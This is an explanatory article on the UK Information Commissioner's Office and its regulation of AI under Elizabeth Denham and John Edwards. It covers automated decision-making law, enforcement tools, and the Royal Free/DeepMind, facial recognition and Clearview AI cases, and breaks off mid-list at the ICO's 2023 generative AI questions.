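# The UK Information Commissioner's Office on AI under Elizabeth Denham and John Edwards

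## The Commissioner's office and its powers over AI

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the UK's regulator of data protection and freedom of information until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over its work. Data protection law governs how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. The main such law is the UK GDPR, which the UK kept from European Union law after Brexit and has since amended.

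The UK GDPR covers personal data whether it is processed in a spreadsheet or by a neural network. AI systems commonly learn from personal data, and many then sort, score or describe people, so the ICO came to regulate AI without a statute on the subject. In February 2024 John Edwards, Information Commissioner from 2022 to 2026, said the UK already had an AI regulation: "It is called the UK GDPR". The remark heads a podcast listing, Chartable's *Stephen Almond (ICO)*.

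### An office that was one person

The ICO was legally a "corporation sole", a legal person that consists of a single office-holder and continues unchanged when the holder changes. This form dated from 1984, according to *ICO has to prioritise its functions*, by Privacy Laws & Business. All the regulator's statutory powers and responsibilities belonged to the Information Commissioner, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Under the ICO's *Scheme of Delegations*, the Commissioner delegated functions to staff in particular grades and job roles, but the functions remained "vested personally in the Commissioner".

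The *Data Protection Act 2018* gave the Commissioner a good deal of protection from ministers. The Crown appointed the Commissioner after open competition for a single term of at most seven years, so a Commissioner could not seek reappointment. Removal required an address from both Houses of Parliament, which no member could move until a minister had reported that the Commissioner had committed serious misconduct or failed to meet the conditions for the job. A Commissioner therefore had little reason to fear dismissal over a policy.

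In *The ICO at a crossroads*, the law firm Jenner & Block distinguishes day-to-day operations from strategic leadership, which includes setting regulatory direction, representing the office in public and making the most important enforcement decisions. Strategic choices matter a great deal when a general law is applied to a new technology. For instance, the UK GDPR requires organisations to use personal data fairly, and someone has to decide what fairness requires of a credit model or a chatbot, and which company to question first.

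The courts could overturn the Commissioner's decisions, and the Management Board, to which the Commissioner had delegated strategic leadership, was another check. But the board's authority came from the person it might have wished to restrain. Nicola Wood, its senior independent director, wrote in the ICO's *Senior Independent Director's report* that members had long wanted a statutory board, which would bring "clearer independent accountability". Paul Arnold, the chief executive, made a more practical case for one at a privacy conference, according to the IAPP's *ICO CEO Paul Arnold on what's ahead for the agency's reforms*. He said that data protection had grown more complex and that the single office-holder's workload had grown with it.

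### What the law asks of a lender

Suppose a lender trains a model on past customers' records and uses it to refuse loans. The ICO's *About this guidance*, the introduction to its main AI guidance, lists classifying credit risk among the familiar uses of machine learning.

The lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. A software firm that only runs the model on the lender's instructions is a processor, with narrower duties. If the firm also feeds applicants' data into its own product, it probably becomes a controller for that part. The ICO tells organisations to work out these roles for each specific operation in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* An organisation remains responsible for decisions it hands to software. Hodge (2026) reported a strong warning from the regulator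 on this point in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

The lender next needs a lawful basis, one of the grounds on which the law permits the use of personal data. It needs one for training the model and another for scoring an applicant, since the ICO wants organisations to separate each distinct operation and find a purpose and a basis for each, as UKAuthority reports in *ICO publishes guidance on data protection in AI*. For training, the likely basis is legitimate interests, which doesn't require consent, but the use must be necessary and people's rights must not outweigh the lender's interest. The lender also has to deal with a change of purpose, because customers gave their details to borrow money, not to build a model. But Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, finds that the 2026 reforms give organisations "significantly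 more latitude" to reuse personal data for AI training.

Before it starts, the lender must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people and what it will do about them. As SCL, a society for technology lawyers, explains in *AI and Data Protection*, the law requires one where systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lending model fits that description. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes the kinds of risk from automated decision-making (ADM) that belong in the assessment. A model that learns from past decisions can repeat or amplify old discrimination. It can also misjudge an individual by the habits of a group, and errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of applicants. If the lender cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before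 going ahead.

Transparency requires the lender to tell applicants that it uses such a system. If the decision is fully automated, the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* also calls for meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. This can be difficult because the lender may struggle to understand a complex model itself. Under Elizabeth Denham, Edwards's predecessor, the ICO wrote separate guidance on explaining AI decisions.

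Accuracy has two meanings here, so engineers and lawyers can easily misunderstand each other. *ICO's third consultation on generative AI*, by Bird & Bird, contrasts the legal duty to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date with statistical accuracy, which is how often a model's outputs match correctly labelled test data. If the lender's file records a payment as missed when the customer made it, the data is inaccurate and the lender must correct it. If the model wrongly predicts default for one good customer in twenty, that is a statistical error, which does not by itself break the accuracy rule. According to GRC World Forums, the ICO's position is that the rule covers outputs as well as inputs but does not require 100% accuracy. The lender still has to allow for the chance of a mistake and its effect on the person concerned.

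Customers also have rights of their own. They can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, object to profiling or demand erasure. These rights work well enough on the lender's files. They work less well on the trained model: the regulator accepts that it remains an open problem how a person gets details out of a model that has already learned from them, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

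### Automated decisions before and after 5 February 2026

The duties described so far would apply even if a human underwriter read the model's score and then decided. A further rule applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, people had the right not to be subject to such a decision if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The ICO gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such an effect. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorised it, or if the person had given explicit consent. A lender would normally have relied on the contract exception, and would then have had to show why automation was necessary when a human could have read the application.

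Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new rule is not retroactive. For ordinary personal data the lender no longer has to fit within one of three exceptions. It may automate the refusal on any suitable lawful basis, legitimate interests included, if it provides four safeguards:

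- information about the decision
- a chance for the applicant to make representations
- human intervention on request
- a way to contest the outcome

Two prohibitions remain. The lender may not base a fully automated significant decision, even partly, on special category data (such as health, ethnicity or religion) unless the applicant has explicitly consented, or a contractual or legal ground applies together with a substantial public interest. This could affect a lender that feeds bank transactions into its model, since payments to a clinic or a church may reveal a person's health or religion. The lender also may not rely, even partly, on "recognised legitimate interests" for such a decision. These are pre-approved public-interest purposes for which an organisation need not weigh the effect on people's rights.

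Under Article 22A, a decision is "solely" automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO interprets this strictly in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The human must review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough, because some applicants never receive one, and designing the system does not count either. On this reading, a lender whose loan officer clicks "confirm" on every refusal is still subject to the rules on solely automated decisions. The rules do not cover a business that only has software apply a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards to accept. The ICO's interpretation is not final, because Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval,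 on what counts as meaningful involvement.

In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, the ICO suggests that a borrower refused a loan by an automated system might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. A general privacy notice is not enough. The lender must act on a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex. If the lender's reviewers repeatedly overturn the system's decisions, the ICO treats that as a sign that the system may be faulty.

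The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sees more flexibility for controllers and more legal clarity in the new rules, but borrowers may be worse off. The old rule restricted automated decisions before they were made, whereas most of the new protection depends on applicants reading the explanation and objecting. The ICO itself warns that people in precarious finances may be less able to understand or challenge an automated decision, and they are often the people whom lending models reject.

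### From guidance to fines

The regulator has six main tools for dealing with such a lender, set out here from mildest to strongest.

| Tool | What the regulator does | Effect on the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Publishes its reading of the law and advice on good practice | No new duty, but fair warning of how the regulator will judge it |
| Regulatory sandbox | Advises while the lender develops a new use of data | Voluntary; the lender applies to join |
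| Audit | Examines systems, records and governance, by agreement or under compulsion | Must cooperate if the audit is compulsory |
| Reprimand | States formally that the lender broke the law | Bad publicity, no payment |
| Enforcement notice | Orders the lender to do something or stop doing it, sometimes after a preliminary notice | Must comply |
| Fine | Imposes a penalty of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Must pay |

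Part 5 of the 2018 Act, *The Information Commissioner*, sets procedures for using the investigative powers. The regulator must serve an information notice under section 142 to demand information from a controller, and must carry out audits in accordance with section 146. The maximum fine for a lender with a turnover of £1 billion would be £40 million. An enforcement notice could do more damage than the fine if it ordered the lender to stop using a model that its whole business depended on.

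In practice the ICO rarely used the stronger tools. In *The ICO at a turning point*, Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues found eight fines under the UK GDPR, worth £32.4 million, and two enforcement notices in the ICO's figures for 2025/26. Reddit and Capita, an outsourcing company, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the money. The ICO took 2% of personal data breach reports to a formal investigation and closed 91% with informal advice. It also received 76,743 data protection complaints, almost double the previous year's number, and assessed and responded to only 27.4% of complaints within 90 days.

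The ICO funded all of this work from one budget. Its *Financial Report* (2026) puts income for the year at £111.9 million. Fines added little to that, because most of the money from them goes to the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. Technologists could not spend the hours they used advising companies in the sandbox on investigating others, and when Commissioners spoke of "enforcement" or of "enabling innovation", they were partly describing how they meant to divide those hours.

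There are good arguments for emphasising either guidance or investigations. Guidance written once can reach every lender in the country, and advice at the design stage may prevent harm that no later fine would undo. But lenders can ignore guidance. An investigation covers only one company, occupies lawyers and engineers for a long time and may end in an appeal, yet it gives other lenders a reason to read the guidance. Bishop and colleagues observe that the 2025/26 figures may offer organisations "a degree of comfort", which would reassure firms that made honest mistakes but weaken deterrence.

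According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), the 2025 Act gives the regulator a principal objective and a list of matters to which it must have regard, including the promotion of innovation. Statute does not set how many investigators the regulator should hire. That remains a matter of judgement, and until September 2026 the Commissioner had the final say.

### People and posts

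- **Elizabeth Denham:** Information Commissioner, 2016 to 2021.
- **John Edwards:** Information Commissioner from January 2022. Edwards stepped back from duties on 26 February 2026 and resigned on 19 June 2026, as the ICO's *Introduction* to its last annual report records.
- **Stephen Almond:** Director of Technology and Innovation from early 2021, according to WiredGov's *ICO Technology team strengthened with new appointment* (2021), and executive director for regulatory risk from March 2023, according to The Org's *Stephen Almond*. On 17 July 2025 Figueiredo (2025), of the news service MLex, reported that Almond would leave the ICO that September.
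- **William Malcolm:** executive director of regulatory risk and innovation, in succession to Almond. Malcolm came from Google, with a start date of 26 August 2025, as Figueiredo reported in *UK privacy regulator hires Google senior director amid executive turnover* (2025). On the announced dates Malcolm took up the post shortly before Almond left the office.
- **Richard Nevinson:** director of technology regulation, in post by October 2026, when Heaton quoted Nevinson on AI agents.
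- **Paul Arnold:** at the ICO since 1998 and deputy chief executive from April 2017, according to Credit Connect's *ICO appoints new Deputy CEO and Deputy Commissioner* (2017). Arnold became chief executive in June 2025, took on the Commissioner's reserved powers on 10 June 2026 and has led the Information Commission as interim chief executive since 30 September 2026.

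## Elizabeth Denham, 2016–2021: guidance, audits and first test cases

Elizabeth Denham became Information Commissioner in July 2016, after serving as privacy commissioner for British Columbia in Canada. The Data Protection Act 1998 was still in force and capped fines at £500,000. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the UK GDPR is based, took effect in May 2018. Much of what Denham said about AI concerned whether data protection law was adequate for it. She thought it was, as long as organisations assessed the risks before launching a system.

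### The case for the existing law

The ICO set out its thinking in a March 2017 discussion paper, *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection*. Denham wrote in the foreword that big data "versus" data protection "would be the wrong conversation", but the paper describes difficulties in reconciling the two. Analysts traditionally start with a question and query the data for the answer. With machine learning, organisations often run many algorithms over the data to find correlations, then apply these to individuals. They therefore struggle to tell people in advance what they will use the data for, and may be unable to explain the result afterwards if they use a deep neural network.

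Some critics argued that the traditional principles no longer worked because hardly anyone reads privacy notices, so consent means little. They wanted regulators to focus on how organisations use data, not how they collect it. The ICO accepted that accountability for use mattered more than before. It recommended internal and external audits of algorithms to check for "bias, discrimination and errors", as the legal news service Out-Law News reported. But it would not give up transparency, because people cannot exercise their rights over data they do not know an organisation has.

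Denham made the legal argument most fully in December 2017, in a speech to the *TechUK Data Ethics Summit* (2017), an industry event. She said that the principles of fairness, transparency and accountability were technology-neutral, and that people who wanted a new legal framework "miss the mark". But she conceded that the 1998 Act had struggled to keep pace with AI, and that data protection law had not prevented surveillance from becoming the internet's prevailing business model. Her answer, and the main basis for her confidence, was the GDPR, which strengthened people's ability to challenge decisions made by machines but would not apply for another five months.

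Denham asked developers to build data protection into a system's design, and to identify and reduce the risks to other people before launch. She also wanted them to consider ethics in the same assessment, since a use of data could be transparent and legal but still wrong. She saw "no dichotomy between ethics and innovation", but added that ethics "should dictate the direction of travel", implying that innovation should give way if the two conflicted.

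The government had just announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Denham welcomed it, provided that it did not become a regulator, which would "only complicate the landscape". Companies might well have agreed, but the ICO also had an interest in protecting its own remit.

Denham's tone was sharper in *The GDPR and Beyond*, a speech she gave in March 2018 at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The news that week was full of stories about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Denham called AI a priority for the ICO and said she would not let privacy be "carried away on a wave of progress". She compared AI with radium, which manufacturers put in toothpaste and toys and were slow to withdraw even after evidence of illness and death.

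By 2019 Denham was arguing that the ICO belonged in most debates about technology policy. She told the Institute for Government, a think tank, that personal data and its regulation were "indivisible" from discussions of AI, Brexit and disinformation, according to Hellard's *The ICO wants a wider remit where data is used*. This is right for software that scores borrowers or scans faces, but less convincing for AI in general, because the ICO had no data protection powers over a system that used no personal data, however dangerous it was.

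### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The ICO's first big test involved the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which in 2015 began giving patient records to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to test an app called Streams. The app alerts clinicians to signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill. According to Quartz, a *New Scientist* investigation revealed the transfer, and researchers objected to it. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) criticised the project's "lack of clarity and openness".

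On 3 July 2017, the ICO announced that the trust had broken the law by providing the details of about 1.6 million patients (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). The trust had relied on implied consent for direct care, which means that patients who come for treatment implicitly agree that the people treating them may see their records. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data, told Denham that this did not cover testing an app. She explained in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used that way.

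Denham's letter to the trust listed breaches of four of the 1998 Act's eight principles. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), by a law firm, goes through them:

- **Fair and lawful use:** the trust had no valid legal condition for the processing and had not been open with patients.
- **No excessive data:** 1.6 million partial records were neither necessary nor proportionate for the test.
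- **Patients' rights:** patients lacked the information they needed to exercise their rights.
- **Security and contracts:** the 2015 contract did not do enough to limit DeepMind to the minimum data and to narrow purposes.

On the third point, patients who did not know about the use of their data "could not take steps to object", according to the letter quoted in Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017). This applied the discussion paper's argument for transparency to a real case. According to the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the trust did write a privacy impact assessment, the forerunner of the data protection impact assessment, but only after DeepMind already had the data.

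All of these findings were against the hospital trust, because it was the controller and DeepMind was only a processor acting on its instructions. Denham asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise, to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality, complete an impact assessment and commission an outside audit. The trust could keep using Streams in the meantime.

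The ICO issued no fine, which annoyed many data protection specialists. The law firm Mishcon de Reya had thought a penalty close to the £500,000 maximum would be natural. Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, told Quartz it was "pretty remarkable" that so many contraventions had led to no formal enforcement action. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* gives the best explanation. Under the 1998 Act the ICO could fine only for a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and the firm found it hard to see how this one qualified. Denham did not give this reason herself, but it is plausible. The records had gone to a contractor working for the hospital, and DeepMind's reply, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017), noted that the ICO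 had raised no issue about the data's security.

Streams did not use AI. It applied the NHS's standard formula to blood test results and sent the alert to a clinician's phone, according to *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* (King, 2017). The law firm Linklaters, which carried out the audit, also found only "a simple decision tree", according to Royal Free London. DeepMind had sought ethical approval in 2015 for a possible AI research project at the hospital using de-personalised data, but did not go ahead with it.

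One of the best-known "AI cases" of Denham's term concerned an ordinary app from DeepMind, a famous AI company. A&O Shearman calls DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring", since most of the same breaches would have occurred if the hospital had built the app itself. The ruling still matters for AI because developers need data to test their models. It established that testing a product on patients' records is a different purpose from treating those patients and needs its own justification.

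Linklaters concluded in 2018 that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful. Caldicott disputed its argument that the clinician's conscience, rather than the patient's reasonable expectations, should decide whether a breach of confidence had occurred. The ICO closed the case in July 2019 with no outstanding concerns.

### Learning to examine a model

The Royal Free investigation took more than a year and did not require anyone to inspect a neural network, though later cases might. In March 2019 Simon McDougall, the ICO's executive director for technology policy and innovation, announced that the office would develop its first framework for auditing AI. McDougall wrote in *A call for participation* (2019) that AI was by then one of the ICO's top three strategic priorities. The ICO had also hired Reuben Binns, its first postdoctoral research fellow in AI, to lead the work.

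*An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Binns and Gallo, 2019) divided the framework into two parts. One covered governance, meaning the measures an organisation must have in place to comply with the law. The other covered risks specific to AI, including discrimination, and ways to manage them. *Human bias and discrimination in AI systems* (Binns and Gallo, 2019) explained that learning from data does not guarantee a result free of human bias. According to McDougall's *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*, the team published its thinking on a blog for about eight months and asked outsiders to comment on each risk. Investigators needed a method for examining AI systems, and the blog let companies see that method before it was used on them.

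The ICO opened a trial version of its regulatory sandbox the same year, with ten projects. One participant, the identity-checking company Onfido, used it to work on bias in software that matches a person's face to an identity document. The ICO learned how such a product worked from the people building it, and Onfido got advice while it could still change the design.

The ICO's work overlapped with that of other regulators. A bank's lending model, for example, concerns both the ICO and the financial regulator. In July 2020 the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to coordinate their work on online services. The Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in April 2021. The forum had no legal powers of its own, so each member still had to act under its own statute.

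### Explaining one refused loan

In May 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published joint guidance on how to explain AI decisions to the people they affect. It was not a statutory code, as SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) notes.

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, about how an organisation designed and governs a system, from outcome-based ones, about what happened in a particular decision. A rejected borrower probably wants an outcome-based explanation first, such as "your debts were too high". But the borrower also needs a process-based explanation to learn whether anyone checked the model for bias.

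The guidance describes six main types of explanation, which the Alan Turing Institute also lists. The table applies them to an imaginary applicant turned down by a lender's model.

| Type | What it covers | What the lender might tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Your existing repayments are high for your income, and you missed two payments last year |
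| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Our credit risk team runs the model; this named contact can arrange a review |
| Data | What data the lender used, and how | We used your application form and three years of credit records |
| Fairness | Steps taken to avoid biased or unfair decisions | We compare refusal rates between groups and investigate unexplained gaps |
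| Safety and performance | Steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | We test the model each month; this is how often its predictions are wrong |
| Impact | How the lender considers effects on people and society | We considered what a refusal does to applicants, and you can reapply after correcting an error |

The first and third rows are the most useful to this applicant. If one of the missed payments never happened, the applicant knows what to dispute. The fairness row is harder to use, because an individual cannot check a claim about refusal rates across thousands of people, although a regulator with audit powers can.

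*Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, says that if a loan officer made the final decision with the model's help, the lender should also explain how and why the officer reached that judgement. The guidance therefore covers decisions that the old Article 22 did not. It is now under review because of the 2025 Act.

### What the AI guidance added

The auditing work also produced the *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which the ICO published in July 2020 after consulting on a draft in February. The draft, titled *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, combined procedures for the ICO's own audits and investigations with controls that organisations could adopt. The ICO wrote it for both compliance staff and engineers.

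The explanation guidance covered what to tell people, while the AI guidance covered the rest of a system's life cycle and problems that ordinary data protection advice had barely covered. For instance, an attacker who can only query a model may still be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The ICO treated such attacks as a security risk for the controller to assess.

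It also asked organisations to record the trade-offs they made. For example, collecting more data about each applicant may make a lending model more accurate but intrude further into their lives, and a lender should be able to show who made that trade-off and why. On human review, the ICO warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without properly checking it.

Researchers at the University of Nottingham's Horizon institute called the draft's section on individual rights "too vague" in their *Response to ICO consultation on the draft AI* (2020). It was reasonable to ask for more detail there, because those rights work poorly on a trained model.

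### Two Opinions on facial recognition

Denham went further on facial recognition and issued formal Opinions, which set out the Commissioner's reading of the law and could guide later enforcement. Live facial recognition cameras capture everyone who passes, unlike a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. Software converts each face into a biometric template, a set of measurements that can identify a person, and compares it with the templates on a watchlist.

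South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were trying this on real crowds, and the ICO investigated both. The ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2019) followed in October 2019. It was the first Opinion under the 2018 Act, according to SCL's *Facial Recognition*. Denham held that the law applied to every face the software analysed, even if the police deleted an unmatched template almost at once. Passers-by could hardly give valid consent, so a police force had to meet other tests:

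- Its legal basis must be clear, precise and foreseeable enough for people to understand when and why the police might scan them.
- The scanning must be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, which is more than merely necessary, and must meet a further condition in the 2018 Act.
- The force must have an impact assessment that weighs the intrusion against the benefit, and a policy document on compliance and on how long it keeps data.

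Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police in court over its use of facial recognition, and Denham intervened in the case. In September 2019 the High Court found that the force had acted in accordance with the law. Denham accepted the judgment but refused to treat it as a "blanket authorisation", and called for a binding statutory code. In 2020 the Court of Appeal supported her main point, concluding that police use of the technology needed a clearer and more specific legal framework.

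The second Opinion, *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021), covered everyone else, such as shops, leisure centres and advertisers. Of the 14 deployments and proposals the ICO had examined, eight relied on legitimate interests for at least some of the processing. Some controllers had tried to rely on consent, but Denham said walking into a shop is not consent to a face scan.

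The necessity test appears looser for a shop than for police. Scanning must be "reasonably necessary", which means more than desirable but less than indispensable, and it fails the test if a less intrusive method could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A shop that wants to stop thieves should therefore consider guards and ordinary cameras first. The benefit of scanning must also be proportionate to the intrusion on every customer. Because templates that identify people are special category data, the shop needs an additional legal condition, usually a substantial public interest such as preventing crime. To meet the fairness and transparency requirements, it must also deal with bias and error and tell customers what it is doing.

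The Opinion gives specific examples of what would probably fail. A watchlist of people suspected of minor offences is less likely to be proportionate, and photographs taken from social media raise doubts about lawfulness and accuracy. Advertisers would find it "challenging" to justify analysing faces to choose which advert to show. Denham did not ban any of these uses, and said it was not the Commissioner's role to ban a technology.

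### Guidance without sanctions

By June 2021 the ICO had completed six investigations into facial recognition outside policing. Denham (2021) reported in *Information Commissioner's Opinion addresses privacy concerns* that no organisation had fully justified its use of the technology, and that none of the systems that went live fully complied with the law. Yet the ICO closed all six cases with advice and no further action.

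This and the Royal Free ruling are good evidence for the complaint that the office preferred guidance to sanctions. A retailer reading the 2021 Opinion could reasonably infer that the only consequence of trying an unlawful system was having to switch it off. Data protection lawyers had already reacted to the Royal Free outcome with something like despair. SCL's *Royal Free and the Road to Hell* rejected the excuse that nobody had thought of an impact assessment, which had been good practice for years.

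The office replied that it had changed what organisations did. All six had stopped using facial recognition or dropped their plans, and those that had collected biometric data gave assurances that they had deleted it. The Royal Free completed every action in its undertaking. Some of the six cases also fell under the 1998 Act, which had a lower maximum fine. Martin Goodson, the founder of a health AI company, told Quartz that the "light touch" in the Royal Free case was appropriate. Tomaso Falchetta of the campaign group Privacy International thought that even this result would send "a strong signal" to companies seeking data.

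That reply is more convincing for the organisations the ICO had investigated than for those it had not. DeepMind and the trust replaced their thin 2015 contract in 2016, a year before the ruling, so scrutiny alone evidently had some effect. But the ICO could investigate only a handful of systems, so it needed other companies to fear the consequences, and they had little reason to fear advice given after the fact.

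Denham did fine companies in other fields, including Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. In November 2021, in her last weeks in office, the ICO announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and left the final decision to her successor.

### The dispute over human review

In her last major intervention on AI, Denham opposed the government. In September 2021 ministers published *Data: A New Direction*, a consultation on reforming data protection law after Brexit. They asked whether to remove Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions, as a government taskforce had recommended. The taskforce considered the rule costly and impractical for organisations that wanted to automate routine processes.

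The ICO's response of October 2021 supported some of the wider reforms but opposed removing the right to human review, arguing that this would not be in people's interests and would probably reduce trust in AI. The office asked ministers to consider extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions, because AI often heavily influences decisions that a person formally makes.

The old rule in Article 22 gave a borrower more protection if a machine refused the loan outright than if an official briefly but genuinely considered the machine's score. Extending the rule to close this gap would have covered a very large number of everyday decisions, including many in which software played a modest part, and the taskforce already thought the narrower version too burdensome. In the 2025 Act, Parliament relaxed the rule but kept human intervention on request.

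## John Edwards and Stephen Almond on generative AI, 2022–2024

John Edwards, previously New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, became UK Information Commissioner on 4 January 2022 and began a "listening tour" of the UK, as Bracy reports in *A conversation with U.K. Information Commissioner John Edwards*. Organisations weary after the GDPR, Brexit and the pandemic told him they wanted clarity. He responded in his first keynote speech with "the promise of certainty", as he recalled in *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026* (Edwards, 2026). In July 2022 he built that promise into ICO25, his three-year plan for the office.

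The promise was hard to keep for AI. ChatGPT appeared before the end of Edwards's first year, and the ICO had to work out how the law applied to the chatbot while companies were already using it. The courts could also disagree with the ICO, as one did in the first big AI case Edwards decided.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of them. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) describes how a search works. A customer uploads a picture, and the software turns the face into a set of numbers called vectors. It compares these with the vectors of faces in Clearview's database and returns the closest matches, each with a link to the page it came from. By following the links, the customer may learn the person's name, location and habits.

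Clearview did nothing to keep UK residents out of its database, which held about 20 billion images by 2022. Five UK law enforcement agencies had run about 721 searches in a free trial, but by the time the ICO made its decision, the company served only customers abroad.

Denham's provisional notice proposed fining Clearview £17 million and ordering it to stop using UK residents' data and delete it, according to Privacy International's *Victory! The ICO provisionally issues £17 million fine against facial recognition company* (2021). Edwards made the decision final in May 2022, keeping the order but reducing the fine to £7,552,800. The ICO (2022) found that Clearview had no lawful reason to collect the images, had not told people it was collecting them and had no process to stop it keeping them indefinitely. Anyone who asked whether they were in the database had to send more personal data,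 including a photograph.

The ICO did not mention the £17 million in its calculation of the fine. Its first step was to remove any financial gain, which it set at zero because Clearview refused to disclose its income or turnover. It then chose a figure just below the middle of the available range to censure the breach for its scale and severity. Finally, it considered aggravating factors, deterrence and mitigation, and left the figure unchanged.

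One passage in the notice may explain the cut. When Clearview complained that the estimate of its turnover was "capricious", the ICO replied that this was immaterial because the fine did not depend on turnover, whereas the provisional figure probably did. Law firms disagreed about whether the company's objections had made a difference. Slaughter and May expected that they had (*Clearview lacking*), while Travers Smith saw no sign of it (*ICO fines facial recognition database company Clearview over £7.5m*).

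Denham had made steeper cuts to proposed fines, which counts against reading the smaller fine as a sign that Edwards was softer. On Travers Smith's figures, she cut the fine proposed for a data breach at British Airways by roughly nine-tenths and the one for Marriott by roughly four-fifths, while Clearview's fell by a little over half. Edward Machin, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, called steep reductions "a hallmark of the previous commissioner" in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Fines Clearview AI £7.5m for Collecting UK Citizens' Data*. Edwards said that he had confirmed his predecessor's fine, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, age appropriate design on the mind of UK Information Commissioner*. The £17 million was a proposal, and nobody knows what final sum Denham would have chosen.

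The decision shows some caution about the size of fines. Under the ICO's policy, companies that use novel and invasive technology could expect action at the "upper end of the scale", but Clearview's fine was below the middle.

Clearview appealed, arguing that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The UK GDPR applies to a company with no UK establishment only if its use of data relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK or monitoring their behaviour there. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview met this territorial test but that the law did not cover its kind of activities, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Clearview's customers were all law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and EU, or their contractors, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains.

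The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling on 6 October 2025. Its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), sets out a broad reading of the law. Monitoring can take place without a human watcher, and can include automatically collecting and sorting images that somebody else may later use to profile a person. A company may also come within the law because of monitoring by its customers. Serving foreign police forces did not exempt Clearview. The same reasoning could cover other foreign companies that scrape data about UK residents.

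Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which listed the case for three days from 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds as whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether services to foreign states fall outside the UK GDPR. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argues that deleting the data could end its business. Privacy International, which supports the regulator, says that only states can claim state immunity.

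The appeal is still pending. If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal must then decide whether Clearview broke the law, and the ICO cannot enforce the fine until all appeals are over. In February 2026 Edwards defended the decision to pursue the case but called such litigation "resource intensive, and slow". Slaughter and May's *London calling* says it is unsurprising that the ICO has since settled with companies such as Capita to avoid long appeals.

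### Eight questions after ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023 Italy's data protection regulator had banned ChatGPT, and almost two thousand academics and technology experts had called for a six-month moratorium on AI development. The ICO's reply was a blog post. In the ICO's *Generative AI* (2023), dated 3 April, Stephen Almond put eight questions to organisations that develop or use generative AI with personal data. James (2024), in *ICO checklist for using generative AI*, and Foot Anstey's *ICO warning on AI data privacy risks* list them between them:

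1. What is your lawful basis for using personal data?
2. Are you a controller, a joint controller (one of several that decide together) or a processor?
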